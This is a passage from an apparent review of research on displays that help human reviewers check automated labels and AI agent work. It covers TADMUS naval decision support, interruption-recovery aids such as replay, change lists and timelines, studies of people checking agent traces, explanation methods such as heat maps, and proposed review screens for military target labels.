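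Many errors came from overloaded memory. Officers shifted their attention between several aircraft within a minute and forgot or confused what each had been doing. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) gives examples that recall the Vincennes: officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one, and attached past events to the wrong track. They also held on to their first judgement of a threat after new information arrived.

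The researchers built a decision-support system for the same two officers and chose to show the evidence about a track instead of simply recommending an action. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, call a display of evidence a "status" display and a display of recommended actions a "command" display. An officer who sees only the instruction "engage" has to work out the reasons for it. Officers who tried early versions also asked for access to the raw data before deciding to engage.

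The **track profile** addresses the memory problem most directly. It plots a track's altitude against its distance from the ship and replays this history every time an officer selects the track. Flight 655 would have appeared as a line rising from 2,500 feet at 44 miles to 12,950 feet at 10 miles. An officer whose attention had been on the gunboats would not have needed to remember an earlier altitude or ask a colleague for it. The panel also draws the ranges of the ship's weapons and of those the aircraft might carry, so the officer can see whether either could hit the other.

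The **altitude trend arrow** is a more compact indicator in the track's text read-out that shows whether altitude is increasing, constant or decreasing. It helps prevent operators from inferring a direction from a single number, since an aircraft at 11,000 feet could be climbing or descending. A designer has to choose the period over which to calculate the trend. In the last minute before the missiles left the ship, Flight 655 climbed about 30 feet a second. If altitude readings vary by 100 feet either way, an arrow that compares readings one second apart will often point the wrong way. Over 20 seconds, the aircraft would have climbed about 600 feet, far more than the variation. A longer period makes the arrow steadier but slower to react if the aircraft begins to dive.

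The system has other panels for managing several tracks at once. The response manager shows which planned actions are due for the selected track and which the crew has already taken. A priority list ranks the tracks that most need attention, so that an officer under stress does not concentrate on one and forget the rest. The version the Navy tested also had a panel comparing each track with the typical features of a threat. The designers removed it because officers did not like it much or use it as intended.

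### Evidence for and against a label

The "basis for assessment" panel deals with errors of reasoning. It lists the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, the assumptions an officer must make to accept that assessment, and what is unknown. Officers can switch between assessments such as "threat" and "non-threat" to see how well the same facts support each.

The panel was meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Hutchins and colleagues cite research in which people formed a few explanations from early data and found it hard to add others, even when later data contradicted the first ones. They also cite a study in which Army intelligence analysts showed less of this bias when displays made uncertainty about enemy positions explicit. These findings give some reason to expect such a panel to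 work, but the studies did not test this one.

For Flight 655, the "threat" page might have listed the shared airfield, the direct course and the unanswered warnings as evidence that the aircraft was a threat. The climb and the position inside an air corridor would have counted as evidence against this. The officer would have had to assume that the aircraft carried a weapon it could use against a ship in order to accept "threat". Writing down that assumption shows the officer what to check. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the ship could send a friendly aircraft to look in a similar case.

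The same layout would suit the truck beside the house. A page for "missile launcher" might contain these entries:

| Heading | Entries |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | A score of 0.91 from images taken before the gap; a visit to a depot that a database lists as military |
| Evidence against | Long objects on the truck's bed that look like drainpipes at full resolution |
| Assumptions | The truck beside the house is the one from the depot; the four-year-old entry for the depot is still correct |
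| Unknown | Where the truck went during the six-minute gap; whether anyone loaded anything at the depot |

The assumptions are the most useful part because the reviewer can request evidence on both. Another drone pass might show whether this is the same truck, and an analyst could check the depot.

Such a list can mislead because three entries on one side and one on the other look like a majority, even if the three come from one source or the single entry is decisive. Its contents also depend on what the software counts as evidence. The false military code never entered the Vincennes's main track file, so a panel that drew only on that file would have left it out. But if the panel had treated the "F-14" tag as evidence, it would have shown the crew their own mistake as support for their belief. The panel therefore needs to show labels that people typed in as judgements, with a link to whatever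 they are based on.

Officers might not use the evidence panel often. The researchers studied 103 judgements about what was happening, from 14 real incidents. Officers had made about 87 per cent of them by recognising a familiar pattern, a quick method that the track profile supports. They had made the rest by piecing together an explanation, which is slower and is what the evidence panel supports. But recognition can also lead an officer to mistake an airliner for a fighter, after a week of reports about fighters flying from the same airfield. The evidence panel may therefore be most valuable when an officer has recognised a pattern and feels no need to check it.

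### The 1996 experiment

Morrison and colleagues tested the system with eight expert teams in a simulated ship's control room. Each team worked through four scenarios, two with only its usual displays and two with the new system added, for 32 runs in all. They varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, with little time and many aircraft and vessels, including several whose intentions were hard to judge.

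At set points, researchers asked each team to name the tracks of greatest tactical interest, then compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the new system, teams named significantly more of the critical tracks at the early and middle points. At the late point there was no clear difference, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious by then. Recognizing critical tracks earlier leaves teams more time to gather information and more options for responding.

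Teams with the system were also significantly more likely to take defensive actions in time against imminent threats. Teams with and without the system did not differ in how often they warned tracks or illuminated them with fire-control radar, which can look like preparation for an attack. The researchers had expected better-informed teams to delay such provocative steps. Some experts doubted that counting them was a good way to measure performance in these scenarios.

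Morrison and colleagues interpret the defensive actions as a sign that teams recognised danger earlier. However, the response manager also reminded officers which actions were due, and a team could act on a reminder without understanding the track any better. Reminders don't fully explain the result, because the planned responses also included warnings and illumination, which did not increase. The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from reminders and how much from track history.

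The teams' conversations give more direct evidence about the history displays. When teams used the system, a smaller share of their requests for clarification concerned altitude and speed, which suggests that officers were getting those facts from the screen. This is encouraging because misremembered altitude was part of the original problem. However, the air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes needed to question a colleague's report, and a display that discouraged such questions could do harm if its data were wrong.

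Observers checked once a minute and found officers attending to the new system in 66 per cent of checks. The officers looked most often at the track summary, the track profile and the response manager. They rated the system's overall usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They also thought the evidence panel helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time to use it, and rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral craft. These ratings show that experienced officers wanted the tools, but not that an officer with a false belief would have changed it.

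The researchers did not have the resources to test the panels separately, so the results apply to all the panels together. One panel may have produced nearly all the benefit and another none. The teams also used an earlier version than the one Morrison and colleagues describe. It lacked the built-in map and still had the panel the designers later removed. The paper does not specify whether the earlier version already replayed a track's history or showed the altitude arrow.

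The larger limitation is that the researchers counted timely defence against real threats but did not report how often teams attacked harmless aircraft. If a display raised the share of real threats that teams defended against from 60 to 80 per cent, but also raised the share of airliners they attacked from 1 to 3 per cent, the published measure would show only the improvement.

Wrongful attacks would also have been hard to study with so few teams. In the earlier baseline study, Hutchins and colleagues recorded two incorrect engagements in 24 runs. Both involved fighters and counted as errors because the teams had skipped required steps, not necessarily because they should have held fire. At that rate, the 1996 experiment would have produced two or three incorrect engagements in its 32 runs, too few to compare the displays.

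### Later TADMUS work

The last TADMUS experiment combined the display with training. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to compare eight six-person teams using standard simulated displays with eight that also had the new system and training in teamwork and decision-making. After a training scenario, an instructor could replay it and pause at a difficult moment, such as when an aircraft came within firing range of the ship while still over its own territory. The team then discussed what it would do next time. Replay is easier to use this way than during an attack, because the team doesn't have to follow live events at the same time.

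The plan included five teams that had the display without the training, but the researchers used them mainly to refine their procedures, so the main comparison could not show the effect of the display alone. Johnston and colleagues also described getting adequate agreement between raters as a major challenge, and they redesigned the scoring tool and improved the raters' training in response.

In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher used studies of how US Navy personnel assess air threats to build a model of the process and propose guidelines for a display. Researchers on the final TADMUS experiment later reported that display and training together had improved decision-making. The trained teams had received both the new screens and about five and a half hours of instruction, so either could have caused the improvement.

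## Choosing between replay, a change list and a timeline

The TADMUS researchers tested their panels only as a set, so their results do not show which way of presenting a track's past works best. Besides replay, a designer can use a change list or a timeline. A change list is a table with a row for each significant change, and each row links to the map. A timeline marks events along a line to show their order and the time between them. In a 2005 experiment that compared several aids, basic replay was no better than having no aid, and by one measure it was worse.

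### The instant-replay experiment

In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes asked 35 people to watch a simulated airspace and report significant changes. The researchers worked for Pacific Science & Engineering Group in San Diego, and the US Office of Naval Research funded the work. They recruited participants through an online classified-ads site, at local universities and within the company, so most were members of the public rather than naval officers.

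Each participant saw a map of an area resembling the Persian Gulf, 170 by 120 nautical miles, with their own ship near the centre and about 50 aircraft around it. To report a change, they selected the aircraft and then the attribute that had changed, such as its range or speed. Slightly more than half of the changes were aircraft crossing inwards over one of three rings drawn 75, 50 and 25 miles from the ship. These were easy to infer, because an aircraft just inside a ring had probably just crossed it. Another quarter were new aircraft. The rest were sudden losses of altitude, increases in speed, turns towards the ship, departures from an air lane and crossings from land to sea, all of which left fewer clues in the current picture.

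Each participant completed three 15-minute scenarios, with an average of 36 significant changes in each. The screen went blank without warning five times per scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for 120 seconds. During each interruption, the participant rated their workload while the aircraft kept moving. One or two changes happened during each short interruption and five or six during each long one.

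The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five tools, with an average of seven people per tool. The table describes the tools and the main results. Its percentages come from *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, a review by two of the researchers, Smallman and St. John.

| Tool | What the participant had | Result |
|---|---|---|
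| Plain display | The map and a window with the selected aircraft's current data | Participants reported 60 per cent of changes |
| Basic replay | A button that jumped back to the start of the last interruption and replayed everything up to the present at 20 times normal speed | Also 60 per cent |
| Marked replay | The same replay, with a red triangle and a "pop" sound at each change; the triangles vanished when the replay ended | About 80 per cent |
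| Live markers | Triangles and sounds on the live map, without replay; each triangle stayed until the participant reported the change | Few misses, but more wrong reports than with any other tool |
| Change list | A table with the time, the aircraft's number and a short description of each change; selecting a row circled the aircraft on the map | All changes reported, with the fewest wrong reports |

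The researchers had designed the change list themselves and called it CHEX, short for "Change History Explicit". It cut response time by 57 per cent compared with the plain display, and participants using it missed nothing. The descriptions in the table mattered because people with the live markers could see which aircraft had changed but often had to guess what it had done.

Basic replay slowed people down. After an interruption, participants took an average of 32 seconds to report each change with replay and 23 seconds with the plain display. While they were watching the live map, the averages were 22 and 17 seconds. When the researchers separated the easy ring crossings from the harder changes, the disadvantage was statistically clear, and basic replay was slower than every other tool, including the plain display. The finding that replay was "worse than nothing" is about speed, since people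 missed about as many changes with it as without it.

Participants kept using replay anyway, so frequent use is poor evidence that a tool works. They pressed the basic replay button 31, 34 and 31 times in the three scenarios, although each had only five interruptions. Participants with the marked version pressed it even more often.

### Why people missed changes they watched twice

People usually notice a change because movement or flicker draws their eyes to it. If the screen is blank when the change happens, they have to compare the new picture with their memory of the old one, and they remember little detail. Psychologists call the resulting failure change blindness. People can also miss something in full view if they are concentrating on something else. In a well-known experiment, many viewers who were counting basketball passes in a video did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk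 through the scene.

A replay shows the movement that the blank screen hid, but the viewer still has to find the important movement among the rest. In their 2006 manuscript *Getting Back Up to Speed*, St. John and Smallman therefore class replay as a sophisticated form of unaided detection. At 20 times normal speed, the replay of a 120-second interruption lasts six seconds. With five or six changes in that time, a participant had to catch about one a second among 50 moving aircraft.

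Watching the replay also took time away from the live map. The replay ran from the start of the last interruption to the present, so it was longer the later a participant started it. A participant who pressed the button three minutes after the end of a two-minute interruption had to watch for 15 seconds. Changes occurred about every 25 seconds on average, so one could easily happen during the replay.

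Another weakness of the map was that its symbols showed each aircraft's position, speed and course but not its altitude, so a replay could not reveal a dive. A replay that reproduces only the original display cannot show information the display left out. If a reviewer's map shows a truck as a dot, for example, replaying the dot's movement will not show whether anyone loaded the truck.

People also overestimate how much they notice. In an earlier experiment that Smallman and St. John describe, participants with a plain display identified only 34 per cent of critical changes, and their confidence in doing the task fell by 26 per cent once they had tried it. The researchers call the belief that a lifelike display must be a good one "naive realism", and they think it explains why people stay loyal to replay. Seeing an aircraft turn is more satisfying than reading that it turned, even when the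 viewer overlooks other aircraft.

### How far the result applies to a reviewer

The experiment suited the change list very well. The simulation created the changes, so the software could detect all of them without error, and the list described in words exactly what participants had to report. People with the list needed about one second to report changes that happened while they were watching the map, roughly the time it takes to read a row and click. *Supporting dynamic change detection* points out that declaring changes was the participants' only task. The experiment therefore shows that reading about a change is much easier than finding it, but not that the list helps people judge what a change means.

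A reviewer's job is different because they already know which object to look at. They examine one truck's past to decide whether it supports the label "missile launcher". The TADMUS track profile, which plotted one aircraft's altitude against its distance, was closer to this task. Replay's disadvantage should be smaller when the viewer doesn't have to search among 50 aircraft, although the 2005 experiment did not test this.

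Replay still takes time, and a reviewer with three minutes has little to spare. A reviewer watching the truck may also still overlook something else in the footage, such as a similar truck on the next road, which could be the one that later appears beside the house.

The list's main advantage is also less certain outside a simulation. In the experiment, software could apply a simple rule such as "aircraft crosses the 50-mile ring". For the truck, it would have to detect from video that someone had loaded a long object or that one vehicle had replaced another. St. John and Smallman acknowledge that automatic detection raises problems of trust and reliability, and that designers have to define what counts as a significant change. They suggest "trip wires", rules that alert a person to an event without interpreting it. Such rules could flag when the truck enters a listed site, stops for more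 than two minutes, goes out of sight or receives a new label.

### Change lists and timelines in busier tasks

In later experiments, participants had to do more than report changes, and the benefits became smaller or disappeared. In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (2015), Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues had 62 students defend a simulated ship. They classified each aircraft as hostile, uncertain or non-hostile from five pieces of information, judged how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and fired missiles at them. One group had no aid, another had a change list modelled on CHEX, and a third had a timeline. In half of the four-minute scenarios, a 24-second interruption replaced the display with questions.

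Both aids slowed people's return to the task. After the interruption, students without an aid took an average of 2.1 seconds to make their first click, compared with 2.6 seconds with the change list and 3.0 with the timeline. The timeline group also defended the ship significantly less well than the group without an aid. The change-list group did worse too, but the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier study found that the same two aids improved situational awareness, so a tool can help with one part of a job while making another part worse. Other work cited in the study suggests that a change list can also reduce people's accuracy in classifying aircraft, the part of the task closest to a target reviewer's job.

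The students with the list spent only about 5 per cent of the 40 seconds after an interruption looking at it, yet they reported more mental load than students without an aid. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to look at a tool takes attention. The list also recorded every change, including irrelevant ones, and they recommend a filter that puts the important changes at the top. Participants in the 2005 experiment, however, had rated CHEX as reducing their workload. The list did most of those participants' only task for them, but it gave the students more to read.

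Two features of this experiment limit what it can show about reviewing a track. First, no aircraft became hostile during an interruption or in the 20 seconds before or after it. The researchers did this to isolate the effect of breaking someone's concentration, but it meant that the list contained nothing urgent when it should have been most useful. Second, the timeline showed when each aircraft would hit the ship, using a bar that moved towards a red line and reached it at the predicted time of impact. The poor result is therefore not direct evidence against a timeline that shows what a truck has already done.

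Scott, Mercier and colleagues tested a timeline of past events in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. They argued that the 2005 replay performed badly partly because users could not choose which events to see. Their display marked events on the timeline with icons, or bookmarks. In one version, clicking a bookmark showed the map as it had been at that moment. Another version could also play a chosen period at about ten times normal speed. Nine students each supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes, either with one of these versions or with no aid. Each student had to leave six times, for about two minutes, to do a task in the next room.

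The aids made no significant difference to how quickly the students recovered. Students with an aid detected 90 per cent of the events they had missed, compared with 75 per cent for those without, but this is weak evidence because each group had only about three people. When the situation was complicated, people who jumped between bookmarks tended to recover faster than people who could play an animation. The researchers think this is because the animation made users sit through the uneventful periods between events.

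One of the complicated situations shows why a reviewer might need history. A dangerous area had appeared across a drone's route, and the student could send the drone around either side. The northern route was better because the area had been moving south during the interruption, but the current map showed only where the area was, not which way it was moving. The aids still did not improve the students' choices in the complicated cases. Scott and colleagues thought the display gave too little help connecting past events to the present situation.

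Participants also found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the bookmarks for threats and targets when making decisions, but used those for routine changes in a drone's status only to complete a report afterwards. The researchers recommend showing only events that matter to the decision and letting users jump to any point in time. University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* reports that in a 2014 study by Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, an interactive event timeline helped people supervising a simulated drone team recover from interruptions faster and more accurately. This result is more encouraging, but recovering from an interruption is a different task from deciding whether a label is wrong.

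The best place for the information also depends on the task. CHEX kept its table beside the map and highlighted an aircraft only when someone selected a row, which avoided clutter during constant monitoring. In a later experiment on supervising a mission, St. John and Smallman found that people did better when new messages appeared on the map immediately. They suggest that clutter may be worth accepting when someone returns from an interruption, because catching up is then the main task. A reviewer who opens an unfamiliar track is in a similar position, which is a reason to show its few most important events immediately, without requiring a click.

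### Checking what an AI agent did

Some recent studies come closer to a reviewer's position, although they do not involve weapons. People examine the step-by-step record, called a trace, of a task that an AI agent has finished, such as finding a price on a website, and decide whether its answer is right. As with the truck, there is one history to check and one conclusion to accept or reject.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) compared two ways of displaying such traces. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers from Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Half of the answers were wrong. For four answers, participants had the ordinary trace, with the agent's text and screenshots. For the other four, they also had a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Each item linked to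 the relevant step and screenshot, much as a row in a change list might link to a moment in a drone's footage.

Accuracy rose only slightly, from 35 of 48 answers judged correctly (72.9 per cent) with the ordinary trace to 37 (77.1 per cent) with the new display. With the new display, participants accepted all 24 correct answers and rejected 13 of the 24 wrong ones. The averages published for the ordinary trace imply that participants also rejected 13 wrong answers there, but wrongly rejected two correct ones. In this small sample, the new display reduced false alarms, but participants were just as likely to accept a wrong answer.

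Average time fell slightly, from 233 seconds to 221. The drop was larger when participants correctly identified a wrong answer, from 271 seconds to 230. Those 40 or so seconds would help a reviewer with many labels to check, provided they used the time to check something else.

Confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 on a seven-point scale. The increase was greatest when people were mistaken. Participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new display. In a targeting review, this could remove a useful safeguard, because a reviewer who might ask for another drone pass when unsure probably won't when confident.

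An earlier part of the same research suggests that false confidence arises when an agent's process looks reasonable, which participants often gave as their reason for accepting a wrong answer. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognised only 39 per cent of wrong answers. With a list of requirements and assumptions, they recognised 65 per cent, though they took longer. The questions differed between displays, so the figures are only a rough comparison. The explanation still fits the truck, because a vehicle that visits a military depot, drives away and stops beside a house appears to be on a mission, and a smooth replay would strengthen that impression.

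Participants also overlooked gaps that the agent had filled with guesses. In one task, the agent had to calculate the cost of family passes to an aquarium. In six attempts it could not find the youth price and estimated it, and the participant noticed in only three. Tracking software also guesses when it fills a six-minute gap with a likely route.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found much the same pattern with a display that selects the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them as the agent saw them, with the same filters and search terms. Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, using either this display or the agent's answer with links to its sources. They could open the full trace either way. With the new display, average time for correctly completed tasks fell from 168 seconds to 130, and confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of seven. Accuracy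 rose from 75.0 to 82.1 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, participants gave the right answer 61 per cent of the time with the ordinary display and 68 per cent with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 28.

Some of these participants used the selected pages as a starting point for their own search. Others mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether it had taken them correctly. In one task, the agent applied the right filters and sorted the results by price, but searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit.

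Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *From Watching to Steering*. They showed 20 people extracts from AI coding agents' traces, either as a plain log or as an interactive branching diagram. Each extract came with a multiple-choice question about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Participants answered 76 per cent of questions correctly with the log and 95 per cent with the diagram, and their average time per question fell from 99.7 seconds to 44.0.

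The difference may lie in what participants had to find. A reader who is asked a question such as "which step caused the failure?" knows that there was a failure and that one of the listed steps caused it. In the other two experiments, people did not know whether anything was wrong. This is only a possible explanation, because the tasks and displays differed in other ways too. If it is correct, a good display of the truck's history might help a reviewer who has thought to ask "is this the same truck?" find the answer quickly, but do little for a reviewer who has not thought to ask.

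People are also unlikely to read a long trace from beginning to end. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 software developers said they checked agents' work by sampling parts of it and using rules of thumb. Zhang and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the steps in their agents' traces mattered for checking the answer. A reviewer who watches random parts of 40 minutes of footage will mostly see a truck driving along a road.

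### A change list for the truck

The evidence supports choosing a display by the question the reviewer needs to answer. A change list is best for finding out what happened, as long as software can detect the relevant events reliably. A timeline is better for the order of events and the time between them, and it shows gaps as empty stretches. Replay is a poor way to find which moment matters, but it is useful for questions about movement or appearance at a particular moment, such as whether a truck turned into a depot or stopped outside.

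For the truck, this means starting with a short list and opening replay clips from it. The times below are measured from when the truck first came into the drone's view.

| Time | Entry | What opens when the reviewer selects it |
|---|---|---|
| 12:10 | Truck enters a site listed as a military depot (information four years old) | 20 seconds of video at the gate |
| 19:40 | Truck leaves the site | 20 seconds of video, beside a still from its arrival |
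| 21:05 | Label changes to "missile launcher", score 0.91 | The frames that produced the score |
| 40:00 | Drone loses sight of the truck | The last 20 seconds before the loss, then a blank screen marked "no observation for 6 minutes" |
| 46:00 | A truck appears beside a house; software matches it to this track; no new classification | The first 20 seconds, beside a still from before the gap |

Watching the four video clips at normal speed takes 80 seconds of a three-minute review, which leaves 100 seconds for other checks, such as looking at the frames the label is based on. Replaying all 46 minutes at 20 times normal speed would take 138 seconds and be harder to follow. If workers spent 30 seconds lifting something onto the truck at the depot, the reviewer would see it for a second and a half.

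A narrow timeline above the list would show the observed periods as a solid bar and the six unobserved minutes as a gap. If the reviewer plays through the gap, the truck's symbol should disappear from the map instead of moving along the predicted route. The final entry begins "a truck appears" because "the truck reappears" would present as fact the software's judgment that it is the same truck, which the reviewer needs to question.

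The list needs strict rules about what to include. If the classifier updated its score every second and the software logged every small change, 40 minutes would produce up to 2,400 rows. Logging only a new label, or a score that crosses a set threshold, might produce two or three. But rules that are too strict hide errors. A rule that logs only gaps of more than a minute would have left out the few seconds behind the trees when the software may have swapped the identities of the depot truck and the farm truck. The list should also include any match in which another candidate scored almost as well, however short the gap.

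None of these experiments tested such a list with people reviewing target labels. The nearest existing tool may be the one in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, which marks an agent's decision points on the playback bar so that users can jump to them. The paper describes a planned user study, so there are no results yet on whether the markers help.

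Software will also leave out things that matter. In a test on 96 traces, the program that Zhang and colleagues used to select evidence missed 14 per cent of the pages that human annotators had marked as relevant. The truck's list has a similar weakness at the depot, where the clips show the arrival and departure but not the seven and a half minutes in between. The still from the arrival is there to help with this. If the truck's bed is empty in the still but carries long cylinders as it leaves, the reviewer knows that someone loaded it inside the depot and can drag the timeline back to look for the loading.

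## Showing why the system chose its label

A reviewer who drags the timeline back might see workers at the depot lifting long cylinders onto the truck, but the footage doesn't show whether the classifier mistook the cylinders for launch tubes. An interface can explain the label with a confidence score, a heat map, similar past examples, a list of features or a written reason. In experiments, some of these explanations have helped people make better decisions, but some have also made people more willing to accept wrong answers.

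### How software produces an explanation

Most classifiers produce confidence scores by rescaling their raw scores for the possible labels so that they add up to 1. A score of 0.91 for "missile launcher" means that this label scored far higher than the others, but it doesn't show which part of the image led to that result. Still, in a study of 72 people cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), trust in an AI system rose with its confidence scores. That trust is justified only if the scores are well calibrated, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) treats calibration as a condition for relying on AI appropriately.

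Software can make a heat map by hiding parts of the image and measuring how the score changes. One common method, LIME, divides the image into patches, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple formula that estimates how much each patch contributed to the score. Suppose the truck's score falls from 0.91 to 0.35 when the software hides the cylinders, but only to 0.88 when it hides the cab. The cylinders will be bright on the heat map and the cab dark, but the map won't show whether the cylinders are launch tubes or drainpipes.

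The Grad-CAM method instead calculates how strongly the classifier's score responds to activity in one of the network's last layers. This is quick, but the result can be coarse. If the network reduces the image to a seven-by-seven grid, the heat map starts as 49 squares, which the software then smooths. If a seven-metre truck filled the picture, each square would cover about a metre, which is too much to separate a tube from the bracket that holds it.

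To find similar past examples, the software turns each image into a long list of numbers and looks for stored images with the closest lists. It might display three earlier trucks that analysts labelled "missile launcher". It can also display a counterfactual, which is either the most similar image with a different label or an altered version of the truck that the classifier would label "civilian truck". The reviewer can compare the truck with these pictures, but a resemblance doesn't prove that the label is correct. The earlier labels may be wrong, and if the archive has no trucks loaded with pipes, the closest match to such a truck may well be a launcher.

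A feature list names things a person can look for, such as a radar dish or a gun. Some classifiers detect these features and calculate the label from them. Others label the image directly, and separate software then estimates which features mattered. The reviewer can check each item, but the label may be wrong even if every item is correct. Some systems also let a user correct a feature, such as by changing "launch tube" to "pipe", and then recalculate the label. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that such corrections did not significantly improve people's accuracy and could lead them to trust the system too much. Experts who had heat maps as well as feature lists were right 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent without heat maps, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

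Written reasons usually come from a language model. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested a medical system in which the model received an X-ray and the diagnosis that a classifier had already chosen, then wrote a reason for that diagnosis. The model had learned to do this from real radiologists' reports, so it wrote like a doctor. A targeting system built this way would produce a fluent argument for "missile launcher" whether or not the label was right.

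The software calculates all of these explanations from the image and the label, so none of them is new evidence about the truck. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation cannot improve the expected performance of an ideal decision-maker who extracts everything relevant from the available data. An explanation can still help real reviewers by directing them to evidence they would have missed.

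### Two designs for military reviewers

The Future Combat Air System is a European project to replace aircraft such as the Eurofighter, with a planned start in 2040. To encourage discussion of the ethics of AI in such a system, researchers from Fraunhofer FKIE, Airbus and a smaller company built a simulation of one operator's job. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch et al., 2023) describes the software, and FCAS Forum slides with the same title (2021) set out the scenario.

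The operator controls an unmanned aircraft that flies ahead of the main force to find SA-22s, Russian-made air-defence vehicles that carry missiles and guns. The screen shows video from the aircraft, with boxes around four vehicles that the software has labelled SA-22, with scores between 62 and 83 per cent. A LIME heat map for the selected vehicle appears on the right. Buttons below the video let the operator confirm the label, reject it or mark the vehicle for further investigation. The operator has to assess as many tracks as possible before the enemy detects the aircraft and shoots it down.

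The scenario makes identification difficult. Many civilian trucks, and trucks belonging to the operator's own side, look like an SA-22. Crews may cover the weapons with tarpaulins or use different camouflage, and some countries mount the system on German-made trucks. If the classifier recognised a covered SA-22 by its outline, the brightest part of the heat map might be a tarpaulin, and the operator could not see underneath it. A truck carrying covered building materials could produce much the same heat map. Two military convoys also pass through while more SA-22s arrive, so the operator must avoid confusing the vehicles.

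The video came from an Airbus pilot-training simulator, and the developers scripted what happened on the ground, so they could have measured how many labels operators judged correctly. The interface collects users' reactions, but neither the slides nor the 2023 paper reports such a measurement.

The submarine display described earlier, from *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, takes a different approach. It prompts the officer for help when the military and civilian scores are close. In the worked example, the classifier gives an unfamiliar vessel 28 per cent for "training ship", which the white paper treats as a mostly civilian label, and 20 per cent for "patrol boat", a military one. The warning also states that a wrong choice could endanger the submarine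 or kill civilians.

The officer clicks a button to analyse the vessel, and the software logs the click. The next screen has a heat map for each label, with the boat's rigging brightest for civilian and something at the bow brightest for military. The officer zooms in on the bow, recognises a whaling harpoon and concludes that this is a fishing boat. A side panel gives the boat's range, course and speed, with a simulation of what might happen under each label. The danger from a fishing boat is a collision, so the officer orders the submarine to dive deeper.

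The heat map is useful here because it gives the officer something specific to check, and the officer can then settle the question from knowledge of whaling. But the two scores could easily mislead the officer. The classifier chooses between 20 types of vessel from a database of naval ships, and the top two account for only 48 per cent, with the other 52 per cent spread over 18 types. If most of those are warships, the military labels together could outscore the civilian ones, even though the single most likely label is "training ship". An officer who has to decide between military and civilian needs the total for each category as well as the top two scores.

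The design also does little about the classifier's high-confidence errors. If a truck full of drainpipes scores 0.91 as a missile launcher, no warning appears because the scores are not close. The reviewer would have to open the heat map unprompted.

A second HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer example, about guarding a military camp, shows that an officer who doubts a classification may need new evidence instead of more explanation. The software reports with high confidence that a group of people is approaching, but it gives similar scores to "playing" and "running" and a lower score to "digging". The officer points cameras at the group and sees children playing. Another camera, aimed at a vehicle on the far side of the camp, shows armed people on a truck.

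The white paper demonstrates its ship heat maps on one image that the researchers chose for the purpose, and it reports no test with officers. Like the Future Combat Air System demonstrator, it shows what a review screen could look like but provides no evidence that the screen would help reviewers reject more wrong labels.

### Heat maps in factories and hospitals

The closest evidence on reviewers' accuracy comes from experiments in civilian jobs where people inspect images with an AI system's advice. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two of them. The classifiers are now old, but the experiments are still useful evidence of how people use heat maps.

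In a 2021 experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. Everyone had a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from the AI. The researchers also gave some workers, chosen at random, a heat map highlighting where the board differed from a faultless one. In a 2024 experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. Again, everyone had the AI's score and only some had heat maps.

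Heat maps improved overall performance in both groups without slowing people down. The researchers averaged people's accuracy on images with a problem and on images without one, so that the rarer type counted equally. This average rose from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent for the factory workers and from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent for the radiologists. However, the two groups treated the AI's mistakes differently.

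| Group | Wrong AI labels rejected | Right AI labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% |
| Factory workers, score and heat map | 96.9% | 1.4% |
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 50.8% | 17.9% |

The factory workers with heat maps scrutinised the AI's labels better, rejecting more of the wrong ones and fewer of the right ones. The radiologists with heat maps rejected fewer of both, so they performed better overall only because they accepted more of the AI's correct answers. Radiologists found 90.4 per cent of the lesions with or without heat maps.

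The figures for wrong labels depend on very few images. The AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The drop from 57.7 to 50.8 per cent may therefore reflect the particular X-rays that the researchers chose. The factory workers with heat maps scored 96.3 per cent on average, only slightly better than the 95.6 per cent the AI would have scored alone.

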